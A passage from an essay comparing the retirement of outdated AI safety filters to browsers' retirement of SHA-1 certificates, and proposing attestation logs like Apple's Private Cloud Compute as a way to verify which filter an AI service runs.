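Hosted AI is also much easier to update than the web was. Browser makers had to wait for site owners to replace their SHA-1 certificates one by one, whereas a developer that replaces a filter on its own servers updates every customer at once. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5's safeguards, for example, did not require a visit to each customer. A retirement date for a filter could therefore be weeks away rather than years, if a better filter existed.

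However, AI has no common check at the point of use. A browser examined the certificate on every visit, so enforcement didn't depend on the site owner being honest about the hash function. A chatbot user can't tell which filter examined an answer or which tests the developer relied on before releasing the model. Anyone who might enforce a retirement date has to trust the developer's account or investigate.

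This is probably the greatest weakness, but it isn't inevitable. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes something close to the missing check, which Apple built for its own AI service. Apple publishes fingerprints of the service's server software in an append-only log, much like the logs used for certificates. An iPhone sends a request only after the server proves that it is running software from the log.

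Apple designed this to protect privacy. A similar system could let a company's software refuse any AI service that still ran a retired version of a filter. It would prove only which filter was running, not that the filter worked. Browsers did not test the strength of SHA-1 either; they rejected certificates that named it, after cryptographers had shown it was weak. The harder part would be getting competitors to adopt the same system, since Apple makes both the phone and the server software and did not need another company's agreement.
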